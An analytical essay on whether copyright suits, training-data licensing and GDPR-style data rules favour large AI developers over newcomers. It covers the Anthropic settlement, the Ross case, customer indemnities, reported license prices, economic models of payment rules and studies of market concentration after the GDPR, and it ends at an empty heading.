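The number of works is often in dispute. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files, but many were duplicates, and others were books whose owners had not registered them in time to claim statutory damages. Rijo reports that the publishers in the news cases want damages for each article. But US law counts all parts of a compilation as one work, so OpenAI could argue that a day's newspaper is a single work. If an average issue had 100 articles, counting by issue would cut every figure in the last row by 99%, to between $81 million and $16 billion. The publishers could reply that they also publish each article separately online.

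Anthropic settled before a jury could set damages, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 per book, four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. LexisNexis calls the $1.5 billion total the largest known copyright payout in US history. It may still have been a good deal for Anthropic, which had already lost on the pirated library. If the company thought a jury would award either $750 or $30,000 per book, settling was cheaper than the expected award if the chance of the higher figure was above about 8%. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not the models. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not license the books for future training.

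Few small developers could have afforded the same settlement. By March 2024, AI21 Labs had raised less than even the $362 million minimum, and AI21 Labs, Cohere and Mistral AI together had raised less than the $1.5 billion settlement. A small developer that copied the same pirated libraries would probably have gone bankrupt, and the authors would have collected only part of what they were owed. Such a company is therefore less attractive to sue for money, but a copyright owner could still sue to stop the copying.

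Settlements also leave the law unclear for everyone else. By paying to settle its case, Anthropic gave up the chance of an appeals court ruling on whether training is fair use. Startups benefit from being able to cite Alsup's opinion, but no other judge has to follow it. The only appellate ruling so far went against the developer.

### What can be learned from Ross and Anthropic

Ross closed about four years before any judge decided its fair use defense and more than five years before the appeals court did. No court had ordered it to pay anything. A lawsuit can therefore put a developer out of business, regardless of who would have won, if it lasts longer than the developer's money.

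Suppose that defending a copyright lawsuit costs $4 million a year, an invented figure. A six-year defense would cost $24 million, which could be all the money a small startup has. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than six hours. Legal fees may understate the burden on the startup, because its founders also have to work on the case and explain it to every new investor.

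However, Ross kept defending the suit after shutting down, so somebody was still paying for lawyers. It apparently could not fund both a product and a defense. The company's own explanation also warrants some caution, since founders have a reason to blame a competitor's lawsuit rather than weak sales or a product launched too early.

Ross copied from the company it was trying to replace, whereas Anthropic was not trying to sell the books it copied. By Brinsa's account of the opinion, Ross also tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. Anthropic's behavior was hardly better, since it used pirated books. The authors suing Anthropic could accept money, while Thomson Reuters wanted to remove a competitor and had already refused to sell a license.

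Timing may explain which developers survive as much as size does. Ross needed money in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT made investors eager to fund AI companies. Anthropic was fairly small when music publishers first sued it in October 2023, but investors kept funding it while several copyright suits were pending.

A better test would compare Ross with similar startups that nobody sued. One candidate is Casetext, which also sold an AI legal research tool. It stayed in business and built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters bought it for $650 million in 2023. This suggests that a newcomer could compete with Westlaw without copying its headnotes, although the acquisition ended Casetext's independence. One such comparison cannot separate the effect of the lawsuit from differences in management, products or luck.

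### Other small developers

Music lawsuits offer some of the clearest evidence of what happens to small developers that settle. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for training song generators on their recordings. By March 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed Udio as having settled with two of the three and Suno with one. Neither developer had closed, but the settlements changed what they could sell. Under its deal with Universal, Udio stopped letting users download their songs and agreed to build a licensed service that keeps new songs on its platform. Suno agreed with Warner to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to limit downloads.

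Each company now depends on licenses from firms that sell competing music and can set the terms of renewal. Investors did not seem deterred, as Suno raised $250 million in November 2025, the same month it settled with Warner, while the other two record companies were still suing it.

Several other small firms are defendants, including the image developers Stability AI and Midjourney, the video developer Runway, the voice company Lovo and the language model developer Cohere. Midjourney and Runway were still active in November 2026, when they supported OpenAI in the Times case. In *The open questions in US generative AI copyright litigation* (2026), Cleary Gottlieb expected the case against Stability AI to reach a decisive stage that year. MosaicML is also a defendant. The software company Databricks bought it in 2023, before the authors sued, so their suit cannot have caused the sale.

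These examples do not establish that copyright drives out small developers. Ross's owners blamed a lawsuit for its closure, while Suno and Udio survived but gave up some control over their products. All three were specialized companies, and none was trying to build a frontier model. A list of lawsuits also leaves out startups that never got funded.

### Promises to defend customers

Copyright suits can also favor large developers through their contracts with customers. A business that publishes an AI-generated picture or paragraph could face a claim from someone whose work the output resembles. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain customers against such claims and pay what those customers owed. These promises, called indemnities, typically cover paying business customers, and only if they leave the safety filters on and do not try to infringe. Google's indemnity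 also covers claims about its training data.

A large developer can cheaply indemnify its customers against copyright claims. Claims against any one customer are rare, the developer can spread their cost over many customers, and it already employs lawyers to defend its training in court. A startup can offer the same indemnity, but it can't pay out more than its assets are worth.

Suppose a bank thinks its use of AI carries a 1% chance each year of a $20 million claim, which is an expected cost of $200,000 a year. If the bank would pay a large developer $1 million a year for a model with a full indemnity, a startup whose indemnity is worthless would have to charge less than $800,000 a year for an equally good model. A cautious bank would want a bigger discount, because it cares about the worst case as well as the average. These numbers are invented, and the real chance of a claim is probably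 much lower for most customers. It is unknown how many customers have chosen a supplier for this reason.

A startup that builds an application on a large developer's model may be able to rely on that developer's indemnity against copyright claims and offer similar protection to its own customers. One that trains its own model has to provide the protection itself. Customers who download an open-weight model usually get no indemnity, because standard open licenses disclaim liability. An insurer could cover the risk for any of them, but it would first have to estimate how courts will rule on training, and it would charge more while that remains uncertain.

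## Does paying for training data keep new developers out?

A developer can avoid many copyright suits by buying licenses before it trains, and some already do. But a legal duty to license could leave frontier training to the few companies that can pay for the licenses.

Those who think paying for training data keeps new developers out argue that a frontier model has to learn from works other people own, and that licenses for those works are expensive or go to a single buyer. Only rich firms can buy enough licenses, they argue, so requiring developers to buy them would concentrate the market.

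### Who makes the argument

On September 1, 2026, the US government took OpenAI's side in the New York Times litigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) warns on page 4 that a ruling against fair use would hurt competition, "because only the largest technology companies might have the capital necessary" to pay license fees. It predicts an oligopoly, protected by fees that would mostly subsidize old media companies. The passage doesn't estimate those fees, and a footnote takes no position on whether a licensing system is feasible. The department has another reason to support OpenAI, since it describes American dominance in AI as government policy and says requiring licenses would handicap US companies against foreign rivals.

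*Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) makes the case in more detail. Carrier is a law professor at Rutgers, and Slater is a policy consultant who used to work at Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has made much the same argument.

Two articles in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, share this worry but propose a different remedy. The law professor García and the economist Peukert both want developers to pay, but under a license that owners could not refuse to sell. García reports no conflicts of interest. Peukert discloses support, in money or data, from Google and from news organizations, and belongs to two German collecting societies that could earn money from AI licenses. The argument's supporters therefore have quite different interests, which counts slightly in its favor.

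### Works that other people own

Nearly all recent writing is under copyright, because protection is automatic and usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) compares a collection of 12.4 million captioned public domain images with one of 5 billion images from the whole web, about 400 times as many. Peukert also cites research in which language models gave better answers about copyrighted books in their training data than about those outside it.

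Developers who aren't building frontier models have less need for other people's works. Each addition of data improves a model less than the one before. In another study that Peukert cites, most of 310 models fine-tuned on small, specialized datasets beat GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. But anyone who fine-tunes a model starts with one that somebody else trained, usually on data from the open web.

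### License prices and exclusive deals

Few prices are public, and most of those come from press reports.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Is it exclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years | García says so, but the contract is confidential |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | No, OpenAI also has a license |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | García says so, but the contract is confidential |
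| News publishers and OpenAI (early offers) | $1 million to $5 million a year each | Unknown |
| HarperCollins and a technology company | $5,000 per book for three years | Unknown |

OpenAI's deals with Reddit and the Associated Press probably aren't exclusive, although García describes both, along with its News Corp deal, that way. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) mentions that Google also has a license from Reddit, and the Associated Press has agreed to supply news to Google's Gemini. Exclusivity is expensive because an owner can sell the same archive many times. If five developers would each pay $50 million a year, one of them would have to offer more than $250 million a year for exclusive access. Peukert makes the more careful claim that giving a large buyer discounts or early access can have a similar effect.

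The cost of licenses is a stronger argument than exclusive deals for thinking that paying for data keeps new developers out. News Corp's price works out at $50 million a year. That was about 0.6% of what OpenAI expected to spend on research and training compute in 2025, but 35% of what MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, spent in a year. Ten licenses at that price would cost MiniMax more than three times its compute bill. Ten licenses at $1 million each, the low end of OpenAI's early offers, would cost only 7% of that bill.

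The effect on new developers depends a lot on whether data owners charge small developers less. Owners have a reason to, since selling to a startup for $1 million earns a publisher more than turning it away. But a large customer may then demand the same low price, and a publisher may decide that the startup's money is not worth that risk.

The difference in price between buying a copy and licensing it for training is largest for books. At HarperCollins's price, a three-year license for the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion. Buying and scanning used copies at $20 each would cost under $10 million. Anthropic spends $2.4 billion on compute in about three weeks, but most of its smaller competitors could not train on books if the law required them to license at that price.

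Even without such a duty, the largest firms can have an advantage in obtaining books. Carrier and Slater point out that Google has already scanned 40 million books, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. If courts forbid developers to use pirated collections, each newcomer has to scan its own books. Matching Google's collection at $20 a book would cost $800 million, although a newcomer may need far fewer.

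### Permission for the whole web

The known deals cover very little of a frontier model's training data. The law professor Sag expects a market for a few concentrated sources, such as Reddit, but none for the trillions of words in a full training set. Sag writes that music licensing works with millions of songs but will not scale to billions of works. Sag has long argued that this kind of copying is fair use and co-wrote a brief in the Ross appeal.

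A rough calculation supports Sag's argument. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an average web page has 1,000 tokens, that is 15 billion pages. Finding each page's owner and agreeing on terms would cost $15 billion at $1 per page, before any royalties. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $9 billion in total on research and training compute in 2025. The real cost per page could be far higher because there is no registry of owners. Carrier and Slater also note that the rights to each comment on Reddit or a newspaper's site belong to whoever wrote it. For older works, Peukert cites an estimate that clearing the rights can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitizing the works.

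If Sag is right, the Justice Department's warning is slightly wrong. A strict duty to get permission for everything would stop even the largest companies from training on the open web, however much money they had. The advantage would go to Meta and Google, whose terms of service already let them train on what users post, and to xAI, which has the posts on X. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have plenty of money but no comparable platform, could lose ground to companies now behind them.

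Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center, which favors free markets, reply that anyone can scrape the public posts that Meta trains on. But if training did not count as fair use, a startup that scraped Instagram would have the same photos as Meta but no permission to train on them. It could still buy datasets, but nothing suggests they could replace the open web for training a frontier model.

Weak copyright may also favor large firms. The law professor Jonathan Barnett has long argued that weak intellectual property rights help companies that combine many businesses, because they can profit from an idea without selling it. Google can train a model on free articles and recover the cost through search advertising. A publisher that cannot charge for training lacks that option and might have to merge with a developer to get any value from its archive. A small company that makes excellent training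 data would struggle to sell it if every buyer could copy it for free.

There is little evidence that paying for training data keeps new developers out. García mentions xAI's purchase of X, formerly Twitter, and Meta's $14 billion investment in the data company Scale AI, but both happened while the law on training was unsettled, so they could support either side. Google would probably do well whether or not developers had to pay.

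### How private deals can weaken fair use

When a rich company pays to license training data, it can weaken the fair use defense of a startup that doesn't. The fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the original, can include harm to the market for licenses. Suppose OpenAI pays one publisher for training rights, mainly to avoid a lawsuit. A second publisher can cite that deal as evidence that developers pay for such rights, and argue that a startup that trained on its work for free deprived it of a fee. If the judge agrees, the fourth factor weighs against the startup.

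Counting a lost license fee as harm is circular, because the copyright owner has lost a fee only if the law entitled it to one. Courts have sometimes accepted this reasoning anyway. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought a license through the Copyright Clearance Center. The center now sells a license for some AI uses. The Texaco ruling binds Judge Stein in the New York Times case.

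Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licenses, but Judge Bibas counted them in *Ross*. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he had first left the question to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its headnotes for AI training. Sag (2025) reports in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Bibas later found harm to a market for legal training data and gave the fourth factor substantial weight. Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a license, so it could have lost fees only from other buyers or from a future market.

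Thomson Reuters argued again on appeal that it had lost a market for licensing AI training data, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* describes. The Third Circuit's summary of its holding does not mention that argument. Judge Montgomery-Reeves relied on Ross's similar purpose and its direct competition with Westlaw. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, which is an ordinary market harm. The result would probably have been the same without any market for AI training data, so the decision is weak support for the idea that private licensing deals influence fair use rulings.

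The feedback has other limits. The Department of Justice notes that publishers can sell developers access to paywalled or real-time material whether or not training is fair use. A judge could therefore treat such a contract as a sale of access rather than proof of a market for training rights. Large developers also have reason to be careful about signing licenses, because a plaintiff can cite OpenAI's own licenses against OpenAI. A judge who accepted that such a market exists for newspaper archives might still reject the argument for web comments, which nobody licenses.

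### What the economic models assume

Three economic models compare copyright rules for AI training. All three assume a fixed set of developers, so they cannot directly test whether paying for training data keeps new ones out. They are useful mainly for their predictions about prices and the supply of new works.

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) assumes that owners and developers cannot bargain because there are too many works. An earlier draft (Gans, 2024) mathematically models many creators who each sell their own content and a single AI company that trains on it. Some of the company's users can then get the content from the AI. If the keenest reader would pay $10 for a book and the rest would pay various amounts down to nothing, the author earns the most by charging $5. If an AI user has a 20% chance of reproducing the content, the best price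 falls to $4 and the author's revenue falls by 20%. The author then puts less effort into the next book. But access to good books also makes it cheaper to train a good AI model.

Under these assumptions, society is better off with no copyright in training than with full copyright if the savings in training are large compared with the harm to authors. Gans argues for a third option that can be better than either, in which the company may train on everything and owners whose losses exceed a set threshold can sue afterward for lost profits.

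A startup would probably welcome this rule. The startup would owe nothing before launch, and would owe money afterward only if its model reduced an author's sales. It would no longer face statutory damages for millions of works it never harmed. But it would still need lawyers, and Gans's result holds only if the AI company can afford to pay. The assumption that bargaining is impossible is realistic for people who post web comments, but much less realistic for News Corp. Gans accepts that negotiation may be possible for some specialized uses, and refers to a companion paper in which copyright can be desirable when the parties negotiate before training.

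Yang and Zhang model the problem over two periods. Creators with different levels of skill choose whether to work by hand, use an AI tool or produce nothing. The most skilled work by hand, the middle group uses AI, and the least skilled drop out. What they produce in the first period can improve the AI in the second. If plenty of old data is available, as Yang and Zhang think is true of video, free training benefits everyone. If the AI company has used up the old data, as may be true for language models, it depends on new human work. Free training can then slow AI progress, because unpaid creators produce less.

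Some evidence supports that last step. Peukert reviews four studies of stock photo platforms, which found that contributions fell by roughly 20% after a platform released its images for AI training or began to allow AI-generated ones. The studies could not establish why. Stock photography may also be unusual, since AI competes with it directly.

A shortage of new work could favor large developers. In ProMarket, Peukert describes creators who put their work behind paywalls when they get nothing for it. Established developers already have old copies of the open web and could better afford to pay for the new material. Letting developers train on work without paying could therefore help entrants for some years and hurt them later, though nobody has measured how fast this is happening.

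### The European Parliament study

Peukert's study for the European Parliament is the only one of the three to estimate its results in money. In its model, users value an AI system more if it has learned from a wide range of works and those works are recent. A royalty on AI sales pays creators for new works but raises the price to users. Peukert fits the model to US estimates from before the recent boom, when users got about $97 billion a year in benefits from AI and the industry had about $7 billion in revenue.

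| Rule | Total benefit to society per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory royalty, with access to all works | $98.8 billion |
| Private licenses, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free training on everything | $79.8 billion |
| Free training unless the owner objects | $73.9 billion |

Peukert warns that these figures are illustrations, not policy advice. Under the royalty the study finds best, creators receive about $2.2 billion and developers keep about $2.3 billion, so the royalty takes nearly half of all sales, though the study calls it modest. Developers in the model can afford this because the model leaves out the cost of serving customers, but a real company with a 40% gross margin could not.

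The model's result for private licenses is even less realistic. Copyright owners receive about $32 billion and developers $1.3 billion, so owners take more than 95% of sales. Peukert's own count of actual deals was at least $300 million by September 2025. That count is too low, since News Corp's deal accounts for most of it, but owners are clearly getting far less than 95% of sales. The model therefore probably overstates how much worse private licensing is than a statutory royalty.

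The industry has also grown, so a royalty pool of $2.2 billion would now be less than 2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in the second half of 2026. If that pool were still enough to sustain the supply of new work, the royalty could be low enough for almost any developer to pay. But a larger pool might be needed, because AI now competes with many more kinds of writers and artists.

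Peukert sets the level of competition in advance as a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for more competitive markets. By the study's formulas, a royalty does more damage when competition is weaker. A 10% royalty reduces AI use by about 1% at a setting of 0.9 and by about 5% at 0.5. Peukert reasonably concludes that copyright policy and competition policy work best together. But because the model fixes the level of competition, it can't show how a royalty changes competition, which is what the licensing argument depends on.

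The study also advises regulators to set the royalty slightly too high if they are unsure, because underpaying creators harms society more than overpaying them. This advice might change if the analysis included new developers entering the market, because a royalty even a few points too high could ruin a newcomer with thin margins.

### Ways to pay and their effect on entry

Whether payment keeps newcomers out depends largely on who sets the price and whether an owner can refuse to sell.

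| Design | Who sets the price | Can an owner refuse a newcomer? | Burden on a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deals | Each owner and developer | Yes | A separate negotiation and fee for every source |
| Collective license | A society of owners | Depends on its rules | One contract, with a fee that may or may not fit its size |
| Statutory royalty | A public body | No | Small, if it is a low share of revenue |
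| Data intermediary | The intermediary | Depends on its rules | One contract, probably at a higher price than separate owners would get |
| Payment for proven harm | A court, afterward | No | Nothing at first, then a risk of lawsuits |

Private deals are the worst of these options for a newcomer. Peukert notes that negotiating and auditing them takes specialized staff, a fixed cost on top of the fee. They also leave out most small creators, because dealing with each one is not worth a large developer's time.

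Collective licenses already exist in a few countries. Peukert lists the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. The Justice Department says in its filing that the president has encouraged Congress to consider collective systems, though without deciding when a developer needs a license. A society of copyright owners can reduce the cost of negotiating, but it could also use its combined power to charge more, or sell to Google and turn away a startup. In US music licensing, a settlement with the government limits both risks. The songwriters' society ASCAP has to license anyone who asks, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree.

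A statutory royalty works like the compulsory license for songs. It would solve Sag's problem for developers, because they would no longer have to find the copyright owners. The public body that collects the royalties would still have to find the owners, or decide what to do with the money owed to those it cannot find.

García proposes a narrower rule, under which an exclusive deal could last for perhaps six months before any developer could license the same material at a rate set by law. That rate would be deliberately unattractive to owners, so most would avoid exclusive deals. This would address exclusivity, but it would rarely apply if, as seems likely, most deals are not exclusive. It also would not help a startup that could not afford News Corp's price.

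The case for a data intermediary comes from a different worry, that licenses would be too cheap. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) models a single AI company buying from many creators whose works overlap. Once the company has bought one reporter's account of an election, a second adds little, so each seller has to accept less. Prices fall so low that creators stop investing in good work, even though they have full legal rights and bargaining costs nothing. An intermediary would negotiate for all of them and share out the royalties. If this is right, a duty to license might cost newcomers much less than the Justice Department fears, at least for material with many close substitutes. But several developers bidding against one another would push prices up again, and Farboodi and colleagues call parts of their analysis preliminary.

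Royalties based on revenue are hard to apply to open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales to pay a royalty on, even if millions of people use the model. Copyright owners would probably ask for a minimum fee to cover such cases, and that fee would be hardest on small developers that release their models for free.

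## What the GDPR did to market concentration

The evidence that copyright keeps new developers out consists mostly of individual cases. The evidence on data protection is better because economists could compare digital markets before and after GDPR enforcement began on May 25, 2018. Most found that small firms lost more than large ones. They disagree about how much more, and it is unclear how long the effect on concentration lasted.

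### Websites and their suppliers

A typical website relies on other companies to sell its advertising space, count its visitors and host its videos. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts those companies' servers, so a researcher can identify the companies by loading the page and recording the traffic. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) did this for more than 27,000 popular websites. It scanned the sites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France.

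One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its number of suppliers by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, with most of the drop coming within days of the deadline. The concentration index (HHI) across all suppliers rose by 17%. By the end of the year, the index had returned to its original level, although advertising was still about 6% more concentrated.

| Type of supplier | HHI just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
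|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

The index for all suppliers is so low partly because it treats each Google product as a separate supplier. Google's products made up 28.8% of all pairings between a website and a supplier before the deadline and 31.9% a week later. If they were counted as one supplier, Google would have contributed about 829 points before the deadline and 1,018 after, and the index would have risen by nearly 190 points instead of 25.

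Google also lost customers, with the share of sites using Google Analytics falling from 78% to 72%, but smaller suppliers lost more. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the concentration index would have fallen slightly.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a control group, because many sites outside the GDPR's reach also changed their behavior. Johnson and colleagues also had only one scan from before the deadline. These limitations hardly matter for the sudden drop, since little else could have made thousands of websites remove suppliers in the same week. They matter much more for the recovery, because websites' use of suppliers had grown by about 6% in the previous year. A return to the old level by December could still have left it below where it would have been without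 the GDPR.

Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry under the GDPR until the end of 2020, and websites may have concluded that they could safely bring their old suppliers back. If so, the effect of a strictly enforced law could last longer.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it, which let them control for existing trends. They found a much smaller effect, with the index rising 16 points from 951, or 1.7%. Google's overall share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, which is enough to account for the entire increase.

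The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The archive that Peukert and colleagues used loads each page from California, so it records what an American visitor would get. About 62% of their websites were outside the EU and had no EU audience. Those sites cut their requests to outside suppliers by 2.2%, compared with 7.6% for European sites with European audiences. Peukert and colleagues' result therefore largely measures how far the GDPR affected people it does not protect. For visitors in Europe, 17% is probably the better estimate of the immediate effect. The smaller estimate is also less certain than it appears from the number of websites, because it rests on only 37 values of the index, one for each date.

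### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The largest reported effect comes from the market for phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%.

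*Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, so the law did more than clear out low-quality apps. Developers often can't tell in advance which apps people will want, so a law that deters half of all launches also deters many that would have done well. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss to users is about a third of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay. That estimate depends on an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one.

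It is hard to be sure that the GDPR caused the full loss of a third of apps and half of launches, because its reach beyond Europe left few unaffected apps for comparison. Google also runs the store and can remove apps for its own reasons. A survey of 650 German developers supports part of the explanation: one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares are well below a third and a half, although the survey missed developers who had left the business. The evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of apps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large the reduction was.

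Fewer apps also need not mean a more concentrated market, since many of those that left may have had hardly any users.

### Investment, profits and costs

*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviews 31 studies of the GDPR. In the best-known one on investment, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US after the GDPR. Startups moving from individual investors to venture capital funds seemed to suffer most.

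This comparison could exaggerate the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. If each region had 100 deals a month and ten moved to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. Europe would then appear to be 18% behind, although it had lost only 10% of its deals. An unrelated boom in American startups would also exaggerate the loss. Kircher and Foerderer instead compared American app startups that were exposed to the GDPR with American app startups that were not. According to Yun, they found that the exposed startups raised less money and were more likely to close.

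Estimates of lost profits are less stable. In a 2022 draft covering 61 countries and 34 industries, Chen, Frey and Presidente found that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by 8% and sales by 2% on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones avoided the decline. A 2024 version by Frey and Presidente put the loss for EU technology firms at 2.1% of profits, with no loss of sales. The two profit figures don't cover exactly the same firms, but such a large change suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. The journal version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* still reports a 15% drop in suppliers and a 17% rise in concentration, the same as in the earlier version.

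*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing company to study how firms responded to the GDPR, which accounting data do not reveal. The records cover how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they bought between 2015 and 2021. The study compares European firms with similar American firms in the same industry, leaving out multinationals so that the GDPR applied to only one group. Two years after the GDPR's compliance deadline, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American ones.

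The researchers estimated that the price of data would have had to rise by 22% on average, and by 28% for software companies, to make firms cut back that much. Because firms spend so little on data, total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across all the EU firms in those industries, the increase comes to €18.1 billion a year.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data less for larger firms. But their estimates cover only costs that vary with a firm's output and leave out one-time expenses, such as redesigning a database, which are likely to burden small firms most. Surveys they cite put the cost of compliance at from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones, about 41 times as much. If the large firms had 100 times the revenue, for example, compliance would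 cost them less than half as much per dollar of sales. The study also excludes multinationals, so it can't show how the GDPR affected companies like Google.

### How consistent are the findings?

Yun concludes that the GDPR made user data somewhat safer but hurt startups, innovation and competition, and that small firms bore more of the burden. Several of the other studies in the review also found that small firms were hit harder. In one, recorded revenue fell 16.7% at small online shops and 7.9% at larger ones. Some of that difference may come from missing data rather than lost sales, because recorded revenue also falls when customers refuse tracking but still buy.

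Other results do not fit the pattern. Lefrere and coauthors found no significant difference between EU and US news sites in how much they published or how many visitors they had. Zhuo and coauthors found that the GDPR had no effect on agreements between networks to exchange internet traffic. Congiu, Sabatino and Sapi found that small and large websites both lost visitors while medium-sized ones held steady or grew, which is hard to explain if compliance simply gets easier with size.

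The 31 studies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Many examine cookies, advertising or web traffic in the same few months of 2018, and some are still working papers. By Yun's account, only the studies by Johnson and colleagues and Peukert and colleagues were designed to measure concentration across a whole market. An earlier review by Goldfarb and Que, which Yun quotes, found suggestive evidence that the GDPR's effects on both concentration and consumer protection had weakened over time. If both effects faded together, the return to normal concentration is not entirely good news for the law's defenders, because websites may have gone back to their former suppliers by resuming their old privacy practices.

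### The French regulator's reply

CNIL, the French data protection authority, objected to this research in *GDPR* (2025), a paper for an academic event. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its criticisms are sound.

One criticism of this research is that it has focused too much on advertising technology, where firms depend on personal data far more than most businesses do. The average effect across the whole economy would be smaller, as the cost estimates for manufacturing suggest. Another criticism is that researchers can mistake a powerful company's decisions for effects of the law. CNIL cites the app study as an example, arguing that its results reflect what Google did in the Play Store. Kollnig and Binns also argue that nobody can settle the question without data from the platforms. If Google tightened its rules because of the GDPR, the distinction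 may not matter much to a small developer, but a different platform or a different reading of the law might have produced a different result.

CNIL also warns, correctly, that comparison groups are unreliable because firms outside the EU often follow the GDPR too. This usually makes the measured effect too small. If American websites also drop suppliers, the gap between them and European websites shrinks. In the investment study, however, money that leaves Europe for America makes the gap larger.

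CNIL's argument about enforcement is weaker. Critics complain that compliance is expensive and that regulators rarely enforce the law. CNIL replies that "both cannot be true at the same time", but they can, because in 2018 companies did not know how strict regulators would be. A company could have paid lawyers and dropped suppliers for fear of a fine that never came. The sudden drop in suppliers suggests that many websites did something like this.

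The paper's most important complaint is that researchers have measured the GDPR's costs and mostly ignored its benefits. It cites a survey-based estimate that more control over their data would be worth £1.1 billion a year to British consumers, and research suggesting that the GDPR improved cybersecurity. However, a German study in Yun's review found no increase in people's trust in organizations that collect data, which was one of the hoped-for benefits. Benefits matter for judging whether the GDPR was worthwhile, but they do not change how it affected concentration. CNIL largely accepts the findings on concentration. It writes that the law's objectives "seem easier to reach for big players", and asks whether regulators should treat large and small firms differently.

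### Which mechanisms the data support

The best-supported mechanism is that business customers dropped smaller suppliers. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility when a supplier misuses its visitors' data. Peukert and colleagues suggest that a site may therefore prefer a large supplier with the resources to deal with legal challenges. In line with this explanation, sites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with mostly European audiences, although they had less European data to protect. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so these sites risked just as large a fine to serve fewer Europeans.

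The website data don't support the prediction, made by some economists before the GDPR, that consent would be the main problem. They reasoned that people might agree to share data with Google but refuse a company they had never heard of. Concentration rose by 25 points both among sites that used a tool to notify visitors or ask for their consent and among sites that did not. In 2018 most sites that asked for consent made refusing difficult, so visitors had little influence over which suppliers survived. Consent could matter more under a law that required sites to offer a real choice.

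The developer survey and the cloud records show that compliance costs also mattered. They are a good explanation for why apps disappeared and why small firms lost more profit. It is less clear how much they contributed to concentration among website suppliers. All suppliers had known about the law for two years, yet the index jumped within days of the deadline and then fell again. This looks more like customers changing their minds than many suppliers going bankrupt.

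The evidence on first-party data is suggestive. Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the others. Google gained most in analytics, where its share rose by 1.4 percentage points, and lost a little in video. Peukert and colleagues point out that a company with many services takes less legal risk by using data internally than by sharing it with another firm. But websites worried only about liability would also have dropped small suppliers of personal data first.

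The closest thing to a direct test is Godinho de Matos and Adjerid's study of a large telecommunications company. They found that when the company asked customers for more detailed consent, it obtained more permission to use their data and sold them more. The effect was strongest among long-standing customers who bought several services. The study did not include a new company, which would have no such customers, so it doesn't measure how much worse a newcomer would have done.

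### What carries over to frontier AI

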